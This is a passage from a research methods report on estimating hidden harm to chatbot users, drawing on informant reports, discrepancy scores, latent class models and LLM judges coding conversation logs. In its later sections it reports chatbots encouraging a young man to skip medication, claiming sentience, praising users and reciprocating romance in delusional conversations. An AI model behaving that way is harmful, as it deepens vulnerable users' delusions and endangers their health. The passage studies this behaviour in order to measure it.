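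Caregivers who felt worse themselves gave the patient a lower overall mark, by about 6 points for each step down in their rating of their own life (excellent, good, fair or poor). On the concrete questions, caregivers' scores for themselves and for the patient were not significantly correlated, although caregivers who were better able to do things for fun still tended to score the patient higher. Patients and caregivers also agreed more closely about individual patients on these questions. But the average gap between their scores was twice as large, so concrete questions may reduce the effect of an informant's mood without making informants less pessimistic.

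Arons and colleagues interpret the link as projection, meaning that caregivers read their own state into the patient. It could also arise without any bias, because looking after someone who is very ill makes people unhappy. The correlations for the two scales also did not always differ much, and at 12 months they were 0.20 and 0.12. The study supports asking concrete questions, but doesn't prove that doing so removes projection.

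The strain of caring also has a measurable effect. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* (Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,330 people with dementia in eight European countries, using a quality-of-life scale that runs from 13 to 52. Relatives and other informal carers rated the quality of life of people living at home 4.7 points lower than those people did themselves. For nursing-home residents, staff ratings were only 1 point lower than the residents' own. Because informal carers rated only people at home and staff rated only residents, the study cannot separate the effect of the rater from that of the setting.

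Among the carers at home, the gap widened by about 1 point for every 10 extra points on a questionnaire about the burden of caring. The gap would be about 3 points wider for a heavily burdened carer (one standard deviation above the average) than for a lightly burdened one (one standard deviation below). Three points was the largest disagreement that Römhild and colleagues had decided in advance to accept. Distress about the patient's symptoms also widened the gap when analysed on its own, but seemed to narrow it when the analysis included burden. The two measures overlap so heavily that the analysis could not properly separate them. All the factors in this analysis together explained only 8% of the variation in the gap, so burden is a small part of why carers and patients disagree.

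A relative's distress may be a sign of the problem researchers want to find, so it is not enough reason to discount the relative's report. Eslami-Amirabadi, Scheffler and colleagues (2026), in *Additive effect of patient anosognosia and theory of mind deficit*, studied 163 people in the early stages of dementia or related disorders, along with 42 healthy people. Caregivers were more distressed the further patients' ratings of their own abilities exceeded the caregiver's. That could mean either that living with someone who denies being ill is distressing, or that distressed caregivers exaggerate the patient's problems. Another result favours the first explanation. Caregivers were also more distressed when patients did badly at spotting lies and sarcasm in videos of actors, and a caregiver's pessimism cannot lower a patient's score on that test. If the same is true of chatbot use, a study that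 excluded very upset partners would lose many of the users with the least insight.

De Los Reyes and colleagues describe a wider version of this dispute. According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, low mood makes informants notice, remember and report more of a child's bad behaviour. The rival theory, situational specificity, is that children behave differently in different places, so a parent and a teacher can disagree and both be right. They argue that the last 15 years of evidence on young people show that such disagreements are informative. Similarly, a chatbot user's wife who sees him typing at 3 a.m. and a manager who sees him polite and punctual at 10 a.m. may both describe him accurately.

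Informants who are unsure often choose a middle answer. In *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia* (Buchholz, Engel and colleagues, 2025), only 9 of 174 caregivers matched the patient's answers on all five questions. Caregivers chose the middle options twice as often as patients did. They tended to report some difficulty where the patient reported none, and less difficulty where the patient reported some. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a caregiver who disagrees with "no problems" can only report more. But the excess of middle answers suggests guessing, which researchers could reduce by offering "I don't know" as an answer.

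### Whose view the informant gives

A researcher can ask an informant either how they see the person's life or how the person would describe it. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a review of 96 dementia studies. Informants rated quality of life 0.53 standard deviations below the patients' own ratings when they gave their own view, and 0.25 below when they answered as they thought the patient would. On the scale that Römhild and colleagues used, those gaps would be about 3 and 1.5 points.

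Most of the studies used only one of the two instructions, and those that asked for the patient's view often used a different questionnaire, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. The best evidence comes from two studies that tried both. In one, patients scored their quality of life at 34.7, while carers scored it at 32.1 when answering as the patient would and 29.5 when giving their own view. Asking for the patient's view therefore halved the gap. In the other, it also shrank the gap on both measures, although on one the gap was under 1 point out of 100 with either instruction.

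The gap in Engel and colleagues' review also grew with the severity of dementia. When informants gave their own view, it was 0.39 standard deviations in mild dementia, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe, though the last figure is based on only four results. Patients may lose insight as the disease advances, or relatives may become gloomier. Relatives also tend to compare the patient with how they used to be, while professional carers compare them with other patients. A brother who remembers a chatbot user as outgoing may see a decline that a new flatmate does not.

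To find harm that a user cannot see, researchers need the informant's own view. An informant who answered exactly as the user would have would only repeat the user's denial, so a smaller gap between their answers is not necessarily a sign of a better measure.

Asking informants to predict the user's answer, as well as give their own, can show how well they know the user. Suppose a man rates his life at 9 out of 10 and his sister rates it at 4. If she predicts that he would say 9, she understands how he sees his life but disagrees with him. If she predicts 3, she may not have talked with him much in recent months.

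### Visible signs and inner states

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide what other people may report about patients in drug trials. It finalised its guidance on such measures, *Patient-Focused Drug Development*, in October 2025. The agency distinguishes observer reports from proxy reports. The National Health Council's *Observer-reported or Proxy-reported* explains that an observer, usually someone who sees the patient in daily life, reports signs, events or behaviour they can observe. A proxy, in the agency's narrower sense of the word, reports on the patient's experiences as if they were the patient.

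*Observer-reported outcomes*, a glossary entry from the US government research centre NCATS, gives examples such as a parent's report of how often a child vomited, or of wincing that seemed to come from pain. The observer does not make a medical judgement or interpret the sign. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the FDA discourages proxy measures even though it accepts that some patients cannot give valid reports about themselves. For those patients, the National Health Council advises using observer reports instead.

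A relative who says of a chatbot user, "He was at the computer when I got up at 4 a.m. on Tuesday," is giving an observer report, while "He feels that only the chatbot understands him" is a proxy report. A belief is an inner state, but others can hear what the user says about it. Brooks's brother could not observe how certain Brooks was, but he could have reported the words Brooks used and the day he said them.

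Applying the rule strictly would discard useful evidence. The parents of the 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him to skip his medication noticed that he was becoming more secretive. That is partly an interpretation, but it was an early sign that something was wrong. Researchers could record such impressions as leads to follow up and use only the observations to measure how common a harm is.

### What relatives of chatbot users can and cannot see

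A partner who lives with the user can often report lost sleep, missed meals, unusual spending and cancelled plans. Private conversations are harder to observe. The 19-year-old's parents saw the secretiveness but not the chats behind it, and James's friends did not know how deeply he was involved. An informant's report that nothing has changed is weak evidence that a user is well, especially if the user lives alone or works at night.

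Some users have no informant, and harm may make this more likely, because a user who withdraws into conversations with a chatbot sees fewer people. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 users, a chatbot has harmed 40. Twelve of the 40 have nobody who sees them in a typical week. Another eight refuse to name anyone, or name someone who never replies. Informants for the remaining 20 notice harm in 15 cases. Sensitivity is 75% among harmed users whose informant replied, but only 37.5% among all harmed users. Publishing only the first figure would make informants look twice as useful as they were. Researchers should therefore report how many users had no informant and compare those users' conversation logs with everyone else's.

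Informants may also have their own motives. A husband in a custody dispute, for example, has a reason to describe his wife as obsessed with a chatbot. *Attachment Problems and Mentalizing Capacity Relate to Parent–Child Informant Discrepancies* notes that larger gaps between parents' and children's reports are associated with more family conflict. A large gap between a user's report and a relative's could therefore reflect conflict as well as the user's poor insight.

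A controlling partner can mislead researchers even when his observations are accurate. Suppose a woman is using a chatbot to plan how to leave a man who monitors her phone. He truthfully tells researchers that she has become secretive, sleeps badly and has moved money to a new account. From his answers alone, the chatbot appears to be harming her, but it may be helping her escape. Contacting him could also put her in danger, which is one reason to approach only people the user has agreed to involve.

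News coverage may change what relatives notice. After reading about Brooks, a father might interpret his daughter's late nights as the start of a delusion when she is revising for exams. Relatives of light users can serve as a comparison group. Suppose 10% of heavy users' relatives and 4% of light users' relatives report a worrying change before a widely read story, and a month after it the figures are 16% and 10%. Both have risen by 6 points, so the story has probably changed what relatives report more than it has changed the users, and the difference between the groups is still 6 points. This check fails if the story affects the groups unequally, which could easily happen if it describes only people who talk to a chatbot all day.

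The Human Line Project, the support group whose accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed, has collected reports directly from relatives of chatbot users. These reports are valuable because they can describe people who would never report harm themselves. But the users' own accounts were submitted separately and not matched with reports from their relatives, so comparing the two groups cannot show how often a user and a relative would disagree about the same episode. People who saw nothing wrong also had no reason to write to the group. The accounts can show what relatives notice in serious cases, but they cannot be used to measure the specificity of relatives' reports, because that requires a sample of users who are well.

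Developers could let users name a trusted contact when they open an account. Users who are well at that point can choose before any delusion affects whom they trust. The same contact could answer questions every few months, so that researchers can see how the user changes over time. Users may still choose poorly; Brooks might have named one of the friends who admired his mathematics. Users with few friends may skip the step, and a user who becomes suspicious may remove the contact, though researchers could follow up on a sudden removal as a possible sign of harm.

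It also matters when a company questions a user's contacts. If it writes only after its software has detected a crisis, contacts will infer from the message that something is wrong, and this will affect their answers. Such an alert may protect the user, but it is a bad way to measure how common harm is. To measure that, the company could survey a random sample of contacts on fixed dates, including the contacts of users who seem well.

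### Choosing informants and asking them questions

One informant is seldom enough. *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research* describes an approach that selects informants who see a person in different settings and from different perspectives. Findings shared by their reports are more likely to be true of the person across settings, and differences between the reports may show where a problem appears. For a chatbot user, a partner and a colleague would usually be a better pair than a partner and a mother-in-law who lives in the same house.

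Regular contact is a sensible requirement, although it doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the ADHD study by Song and colleagues, parents who said they were less familiar with their adult child gave much the same ratings as the other parents. Asking how often the informant has seen the user lately is safer than asking how well they know the user.

The eight questions below are a sample set for interviewing an informant. Each offers "I don't know" as an answer, to discourage guessing.

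| Question | Bias it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| 1. On how many of the past seven days did you spend at least an hour with them? | Giving full weight to someone who has hardly seen the user |
| 2. On how many of the past seven nights did you see or hear them awake after 2 a.m.? | Projection of the informant's own mood, which affects broad ratings more than counts |
| 3. Have they bought anything unusual for them this month? Did you see the purchase or bill yourself, or did someone tell you? | Repeating family rumours as observations |
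| 4. Do they see friends more often, less often or about as often as in the same month last year? | Comparing the user with a much younger self or with other people |
| 5. Have they told you about a discovery, a mission or a danger? What words did they use? | Calling a belief delusional because it sounds strange |
| 6. What has gone well for them this month? | One-sided reports from an exhausted or hostile informant |
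| 7. Is anything wrong in their life at the moment? What would they say if I asked them? | Mixing the informant's view with the user's |
| 8. What do you think explains any changes you have described? | Priming by news stories about chatbots |

None of the questions mentions a chatbot, and the invitation should likewise describe a study of daily life and technology. If it says the study is about "AI psychosis", the careful wording of the questions will achieve little.

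Helen's sister thinks Helen's AI partner is ruining Helen's life, so she would probably say yes if asked whether the app had harmed Helen. For question 4, she would say, correctly, that Helen sees her friends less often, and for question 6 she could mention that Helen sleeps well and likes her job. The interviewer would then have the facts about Helen's life separately from her sister's opinion of it.

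Informants can still lie when answering these questions, but researchers can check the details they give against bank statements, message times or a second informant, and someone who invents several details is likely to get one wrong. Researchers would also have to test the questions on cases where they have established the user's condition by other means, because wording that works in a dementia study may not work with the flatmate of a 22-year-old.

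Researchers should ask the user and the informant the same factual questions, in matching words. In the Vermont analysis, the correlation between self-reports and informants' reports for most mental health problems was about 0.43 when the questionnaires matched and 0.30 when they did not, so some apparent disagreement probably comes from asking the two people different questions. If a user reports two nights awake after 2 a.m. and his wife reports six, the researcher can investigate that specific difference, and the times of his messages may resolve it.

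## Combining reports that disagree

Users and informants often answer the same questions differently, so researchers need a rule for combining their answers. They can subtract one answer from the other and study the difference, count a user as harmed if either person reports harm, or count a user as harmed only if both do. With plausible values, the "either" rule flags twelve times as many users as the "both" rule.

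### What a discrepancy score contains

Dementia researchers often compare patients' and caregivers' reports by subtracting one score from the other. *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues, 2024) describes one such measure, the Anosognosia Questionnaire for Dementia. Patients answer 30 questions about memory, daily tasks, interests and mood, each scored from 0 (never) to 3 (always), for a total of 0 to 90. A caregiver who has not seen the patient's answers fills in a parallel form. The discrepancy score is the caregiver's total minus the patient's. Earlier studies classed patients who scored above 32 as unaware of their deficits, those at 14 or below as aware, and those in between as borderline. The 2024 study dropped the borderline category and counted everyone at 14 or above as unaware.

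Suppose researchers adapt the questionnaire for chatbot users, and a user scores 10 while his spouse scores him at 34. The difference of 24 is borderline by the older rule and unaware by the newer one. It is also unclear what the 24 points measure:

self-rating = true severity − unawareness

informant's rating = true severity + informant's bias

difference = unawareness + informant's bias

Many combinations of unawareness and bias fit the same two ratings.

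| True severity | User's unawareness | Spouse's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | −6 |
| 34 | 24 | 0 |
| 22 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 24 |

In the top row the user is very ill and even his spouse understates it, and in the bottom row he describes himself perfectly. True severity cancels out of the difference between the two ratings, so a user who rates himself 50 and whose spouse rates him 74 would also score 24, although both report serious problems.

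Some studies avoid the difficulty by assuming that the bias is zero. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia*, a study of early Alzheimer's disease, treats the informant's answers as the "standard-of-truth". Evidence from healthy people suggests that the bias is not zero. In *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients*, Satler and Tomaz (2013) used a 42-item version of the questionnaire. Discrepancy scores averaged 34.8 in 21 people with Alzheimer's disease and 9.0 in 22 healthy older people, who had few deficits to be unaware of. The standard deviation in the healthy group was 12.3, so some of them probably scored above 20.

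A third source can help separate unawareness from bias. If a user reports two late nights, his wife reports six and his message times show five, he left out at least three and she added at most one. Repeating the questionnaire also helps if the informant's bias stays constant, because the bias then doesn't affect the change between ratings. If the spouse's rating rises from 24 to 34 while the user's stays at 10, unawareness has grown by 10 points, unless the spouse has become more pessimistic, which could easily happen if the user is getting worse.

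Difference scores are also less reliable than the ratings they come from, as *Examining parent and youth experiences of familism* notes. Suppose 80% of the variation in each set of ratings reflects real differences between users, and the two sets correlate at 0.43, the average for adults' inner problems in the Vermont analysis. If both sets are equally spread out, about 65% of the variation in the difference scores is real.

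Correlating the difference with an outcome can mislead too. According to *Systematic Review of Parent-Youth Discrepancies in Exposures to Community Violence*, nobody can then tell which person's report, or whether the gap itself, accounts for the association. For example, if spouses' ratings predict which users lose their jobs and users' own ratings predict nothing, the difference will still predict job loss. A researcher might conclude that poor insight costs people their jobs. *Theory of Mind and Social Informant Discrepancy in Autism* favours polynomial regression, which keeps the two ratings apart. A simple version, without the usual squared terms, is:

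risk of job loss = a + b × user's rating + c × spouse's rating + d × user's rating × spouse's rating

Subtracting one rating from the other forces b and c to be equal and opposite, and d to be zero. Estimating them separately would show that b is close to zero here, and d would show whether a spouse's alarm is a stronger warning when the user reports no problem.

### Different settings or faulty measurement

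To interpret a disagreement, researchers need to know what caused it. The Operations Triad Model of De Los Reyes and colleagues distinguishes three situations.

| Name in the model | What it means | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging operations | The reports support the same conclusion | A user and his wife both report five bad nights | Combine them |
| Diverging operations | The person behaves differently in different settings | A wife sees him typing at 3 a.m., and a manager sees him punctual at 10 a.m. | Keep both reports |
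| Compensating operations | At least one report is faulty | A flatmate who is rarely home guesses the answers | Correct the faulty report, give it less weight or drop it |

An average would be fine in the first situation but misleading in the second. If a user's wife scores him at 34 and his manager scores him at 16, the average of 25 doesn't describe him accurately at home or at work.

Researchers need outside evidence to choose between the model's hypotheses. Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, cite a study in which some parents reported disruptive behaviour that teachers did not. When researchers watched those children, they were likely to be disruptive with a parent but not with another adult, so both reports were probably right. Allan Brooks's friends and brother disagreed for a different reason. Whether his mathematics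 was sound did not depend on who he was with, and a mathematician could have shown that the friends were mistaken.

In 2003 the biostatistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed choosing informants so that their disagreements are easier to interpret. Their method is called the Satellite Model because satellite navigation works best when the satellites are well spread out. Researchers pick informants who differ in context (where they see the person) and in perspective (whether they are describing themselves or someone else). For a chatbot user, the informants might be the user, his wife (who sees him at home) and a colleague (who sees him at work).

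Principal components analysis then converts the three reports into three uncorrelated scores, each a weighted sum of the reports. In practice, analysts estimate the weights from the data, but simple weights are enough to illustrate the method. Suppose the user scores himself 10, his wife scores him 34 and his colleague scores him 16.

| Score | What it captures | Simplified calculation | Result |
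|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Problems common to all three reports | (10 + 34 + 16) ÷ 3 | 20 |
| Context | More problems at work than at home | 16 − 34 | −18 |
| Perspective | More problems in others' reports than in his own | (34 + 16) ÷ 2 − 10 | 15 |

The perspective score has the same flaw as a discrepancy score, because it mixes the user's unawareness with the average bias of the two informants. The context score has a similar problem, because a pessimistic wife would lower it just as a real problem at home would.

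Charamut and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of whether the three scores measure what their names suggest. They had 134 adolescents aged 14 and 15, their parents, and untrained observers fill in six questionnaires about social anxiety and related problems. The observers had watched videos of the adolescents talking to unfamiliar, young-looking research assistants. Each score was consistent across the six questionnaires. Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when consistency is perfect, was 0.90 for trait, 0.84 for context and 0.83 for perspective. The researchers then correlated the scores with three other measures.

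| Other measure | Trait | Context | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained observers' ratings of anxiety with the unfamiliar assistants | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Parents' reports of conflict with the adolescent | 0.13 | −0.27 | 0.25 |
| Adolescents' reports of how tense they felt at rest | 0.38 | 0.02 | −0.27 |

The correlations of 0.13 and below were not statistically significant. Charamut and colleagues had predicted the whole pattern except the link between the trait score and tension at rest. For example, the anxiety ratings came from a setting outside the home, and they correlated with the context score but not the perspective score.

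The test is only partly independent, because two of the three other measures came from parents and adolescents, whose answers had also gone into the scores. A parent in a low mood might report both more anxiety and more conflict, and this bias alone would produce some of the predicted correlations. The results support the idea that the scores reflect who is reporting and from what setting, but they do not show that the reports are accurate.

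Another drawback for studying unrecognised harm is that the adolescents' own answers carried the most weight in the trait score on all six questionnaires. If the same happened with chatbot users, a user's sincere denial would lower the score meant to represent his overall condition.

### Flagging on either report or on both

Studies often need a yes or no for each user. Suppose a chatbot has harmed 1,000 of 20,000 users (5%), and that self-report has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 98%, while informants' reports have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. These values are invented, but *Cutting a Long Story Short* found a similar contrast for mental health problems in young children. The children's combined answers detected 14% of cases, with a specificity of 93%, while a single question to parents detected 68%, with a specificity of about 88%.

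If the two sources make their errors independently, the sensitivities of the combined rules are:

either = 1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.79

both = 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

The "either" rule therefore flags 790 of the 1,000 harmed users. Its specificity is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, so it also flags 2,242 of the 19,000 unharmed users, and its positive predictive value is 26%. The "both" rule flags only 210 harmed users but just 38 unharmed ones, for a positive predictive value of 85%.

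Independence here means that, among harmed users, an informant is just as likely to notice the harm whether or not the user reports it, and that, among unharmed users, an informant is just as likely to report harm falsely whether or not the user does. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics. The assumption will often be false for chatbot users. A man who conceals his conversations from researchers probably conceals them from his wife too, so both sources miss the harm. A couple who have read the same alarming article may both blame the chatbot for an ordinary bad month.

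Statisticians represent shared errors with a covariance c, the amount by which the chance that both sources detect a harmed user exceeds 0.21. The sensitivity of "both" becomes 0.21 + c and that of "either" becomes 0.79 − c. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) gives the upper limit for c as the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two, here 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. The table gives results for covariances at zero, half their maximum and their maximum.

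| Shared errors | Rule | Harmed users flagged | Unharmed users flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 790 | 2,242 | 26% |
| None | Both | 210 | 38 | 85% |
| Half the maximum | Either | 745 | 2,071 | 26% |
| Half the maximum | Both | 255 | 209 | 55% |
| Maximum | Either | 700 | 1,900 | 27% |
| Maximum | Both | 300 | 380 | 44% |

When the two sources' errors overlap as much as possible, the second source adds nothing. The "either" rule gives the same results as asking informants alone, and the "both" rule gives the same results as asking users alone. Shared errors most undermine the apparent certainty of "both", because two people who make the same mistakes provide little more evidence than one.

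Informants can also notice the cases that users miss, and vice versa. Users with mild problems may recognise them before anyone else does, while users with firm delusions may deny what everyone around them can see. In the extreme case, the 300 people who report harm and the 700 whose informants notice it would not overlap. Accepting either report would then count all 1,000 harmed users, and requiring both would count none. Requiring both, which may sound cautious, could therefore miss the people with the least insight.

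Assuming that tests err independently can overstate their combined sensitivity. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected nine of ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, the expected sensitivity of flagging patients with either result positive would have been 99%. The actual sensitivity was 90%, because the repeat test missed the same cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate.

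Extra sources can also add false alarms without finding anyone new. In *Multi-method ADHD diagnostics in children*, a questionnaire for parents identified 47 of 56 children with ADHD and wrongly flagged 17 others. Adding reports from teachers and the children raised the cases found to 55. Two computer tests then found no more cases, and by the end false alarms had risen to 58.

With three sources, researchers can count a user as harmed when any two report harm. Suppose the third source is a colleague, whose report has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95. If all errors are independent, the two-of-three rule identifies 44% of harmed users, with a positive predictive value of 75%. Its sensitivity is twice that of requiring both the user and the first informant to report harm, though its positive predictive value is modestly lower.

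### Estimating how common the harm is

Neither rule gives the right prevalence directly. With independent errors, "either" flags 15.2% of the 20,000 users and "both" flags 1.2%, when the true figure is 5%. If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity of a rule, they can correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

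For "either", this is (0.1516 + 0.882 − 1) ÷ (0.79 + 0.882 − 1), which gives 5%. But if the errors overlap as much as possible, "either" flags only 13% of users, and a researcher who still assumes independence will calculate a prevalence of 1.8%. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the formula can also produce a negative prevalence when the accuracy figures are wrong for the group being studied. For example, a sensitivity measured in the spouses of middle-aged users may not hold for the flatmates of students.

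The best way to get those figures is to have clinicians interview a random sample of users, including some whom neither source flagged.

When no reference standard exists, researchers can use latent class models, which treat each user's true condition as unknown and estimate the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce the pattern of answers. Three yes-or-no sources, such as the user, an informant and a rating of the conversation logs, give eight possible patterns. Because the total number of users is fixed, the counts of these patterns supply seven independent pieces of information. Lewis and Torgerson explain that this is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities.

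Two sources can be enough if researchers study two groups, such as heavy and light users. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions: prevalence differs between the groups, each source is equally accurate in both, and the sources' errors are independent once the true condition is known. Equal accuracy is doubtful for informants, because heavy users may have withdrawn from the people who would otherwise notice a change.

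Shared errors cause larger problems. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated 504,000 sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to detect or miss the same cases, and fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the two linked tests, by a median of 9 percentage points, and underestimated prevalence. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 participants this fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the intervals without removing the bias.

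Standard checks of the model's fit did not reliably reveal the fault. They identified the linked pair of tests in only 10% to 12% of the simulations, and wrongly pointed to the other two tests in 50% to 65%.

Newer models can allow for shared errors, but they work best when researchers already know which sources are linked. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), models that included the correct links were much less biased than ones that assumed independence. When the model instead allowed for every possible link between pairs of tests, among both diseased and healthy people, only 78% of runs reached a stable answer.

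None of these models can detect harm that every source misses. Suppose 5% of users are harmed, but two fifths of them show so few signs that all three sources flag them no more often than unharmed users. A latent class model would fit the data perfectly and estimate prevalence at 3%. If informants notice 70% of the visible cases and falsely flag 10% of unharmed users, the model would also estimate their sensitivity at 70%, when the true figure across all harmed users is 46%. The model estimates the size of the group that the sources can detect, and researchers have to argue separately that this group includes everyone who was harmed.

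### Choosing a rule for the purpose

For a single user, the combination of answers matters more than a rule's overall accuracy. With the same invented values and independent errors, each combination gives the following chance that the user has been harmed.

| User reports harm | Informant reports harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 85% |
| Yes | No | 21% |
| No | Yes | 21% |
| No | No | 1% |

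An informant's report of harm raises the chance of harm from 5% to 21% even when the user denies any harm. That is enough to justify a closer look but not to override the user's account, because nearly four in five such users would be unharmed. With these values, the 21% stays the same at every level of shared error in the earlier table, while the 85% falls to 44% at the maximum level.

*The contribution of parent and youth information to identify mental health disorders* recommends that clinicians use the Operations Triad Model to propose reasons for a disagreement and then design an assessment to test those reasons. If a wife reports that her husband no longer sleeps and he says he sleeps well, a clinician could ask whether she means only the nights before his early shifts, and then check the times of his messages.

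The table below matches the methods to three common purposes.

| Purpose | Rule | Next step | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for users who may need help | Flag a user if either source reports harm | Offer each flagged user a private interview before taking any other action | About three in four flagged users are unharmed, and harm that both sources miss stays hidden |
| Estimating prevalence | Correct the share flagged for sensitivity and specificity, or use a latent class model if there is no reference standard | Have clinicians interview a random sample that includes unflagged users, and repeat the calculation with different amounts of shared error | Assuming independence can turn a true 5% into 1.8% |
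| Judging one individual | Keep the reports separate and do not subtract or average them | Look for the cause of the disagreement, using a source that depends on neither person | Mistaking an informant's bias for the user's lack of insight |

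## Finding harm in conversation logs

Researchers can settle some disputes between users and informants by checking conversation logs. But the largest services have far more conversations than people could read, so an LLM judge does most of the reading. The researchers choose what to count, write codes (definitions of what the judge should mark), set thresholds, compare the judge's marks with those of human raters, and estimate how common the harm is. A mistake at any of these steps can make the estimate several times too high or too low.

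### Messages, conversations or users

Suppose 10,000 users send 1 million messages in 100,000 conversations over a month. Ten of them are deep in a delusion, and each has one conversation containing 400 delusional messages. Delusions then appear in 0.4% of messages, 0.01% of conversations and 0.1% of users. All three figures describe the same ten people, yet the largest is 40 times the smallest.

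Messages are the natural unit for studying how a chatbot behaves, while whole conversations let researchers see whether a belief grew. An estimate of how common harm is should count users, because harm happens to people. This requires linking each person's conversations.

If researchers count a user as affected after a single flagged message, heavy use can look dangerous even when every user is well, because people who send more messages have more chances to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one message in 10,000. Someone who sends 7 messages a week has a 0.07% chance of a false flag that week, while someone who sends 700 has a chance of nearly 7%.

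Researchers can avoid this by looking at the share of messages flagged instead of relying on a single flag. Steven Adler did this for ChatGPT's side of Allan Brooks's transcript and found that OpenAI's classifiers flagged 83% of more than 200 replies. If, for illustration, the same classifiers flagged 20% of replies in ordinary conversations, 200 ordinary replies would produce about 40 flags, give or take 6. A rate of 83% would mean 166 flags, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A classifier that is unreliable about single messages can therefore be quite reliable about a long conversation.

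That holds only if the classifier's errors are unrelated. If a classifier mistakes a fantasy novel for a delusion, it may make the same mistake on every page. Adler also chose a conversation that he already knew had ended badly. Before using his method to find unknown cases, OpenAI would have to run the classifiers on a random sample of conversations and see how many also reach 83%.

### Writing the codes

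In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. The users entered the study because they or their families had come to see the conversations as harmful, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore cannot show how common delusions are among chatbot users. It is still relevant to unrecognised harm because users presumably wrote many of these messages while they believed the delusions.

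The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs, drafted 53 codes and cut them to 28 over several rounds of testing. Some codes cover what the user does, such as expressing isolation, and others cover what the chatbot does, such as claiming to be sentient or explaining away evidence against a belief. Each code came with examples of messages that fit and messages that almost fit.

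The code for delusional thinking applied only to user messages that endorsed something impossible or extremely implausible and appeared sincere. It excluded fiction, jokes, other people's beliefs and common beliefs such as astrology. These exclusions prevent many false alarms, but the code would probably miss a plausible delusion, such as one about a wife's infidelity. A code for beliefs held on poor grounds might catch it.

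The judge found delusional thinking in an average of 15.5% of each user's messages, with all 19 users weighted equally. Equal weighting keeps the longest log, which contained 121,415 messages (31% of the total), from dominating the result, but it gives the same weight to the shortest log, which contained only 125.

The judge also found praise or encouragement in 65% of chatbot messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2%. Without logs from users who came to no harm, nobody can tell which of these rates are unusual. Moore and colleagues therefore say that their codes describe delusional conversations and should not be used to identify them.

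Logs preserve the order of events, which surveys rarely can. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too as it was across all the logs. This does not by itself show that the chatbot encouraged the user, because romantic messages come in clusters and the ratio would be high whoever started the exchange. Comparing the chatbot's replies before and after the user's first romantic message in the same conversation would be a stronger test.

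### Thresholds and human checks

The judge was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, it read a message along with the three before it and gave a score from 0 (no match) to 10 (perfect match). The researchers counted scores of 7 or more as matches for most codes, and 9 or more for codes about violence and self-harm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more true cases.

To check the judge, the researchers took, for each code, ten messages it had marked as matches and ten random ones, 560 in all. Three people rated each message without seeing the judge's answer. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human majority was 0.566. Agreement among the humans, measured with a similar statistic for several raters, was 0.613. On this evidence, the judge agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other.

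The judge looks less accurate on the random half of the sample, where it flagged 49 of 280 messages and the human majority agreed with only 19 of those flags (39%). The humans found 25 matches in total, so the judge's count was almost double theirs. The other half consisted of messages picked because the judge had flagged them, which made matches far more common in the full sample than they are in the logs. A validation study should report results for a random sample separately, because a random sample reflects the messages the judge will classify in use.

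Agreement also varied widely between codes.

| Code | Judge against human majority (kappa) | Humans against each other (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses non-romantic affinity | 0.03 | 0.11 |

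When human raters barely agree on a code, as with grand significance, the code needs rewriting, and a better judge will not help. The raters also co-wrote the study and knew the codes well, so outsiders might agree even less.

Humans checked the judge's labels for delusional thinking on 20 messages. They agreed with 8 of its 12 flags and found delusional thinking in 2 of the 8 messages it had not flagged. If two thirds of all its flags were right and it missed nothing, the true rate would be about 10% instead of the judge's 15.5%. If a quarter of the unflagged messages also showed delusional thinking, the rate would be about 31%. Twenty messages are too few to choose between these figures, so the 15.5% is best treated as a rough estimate.

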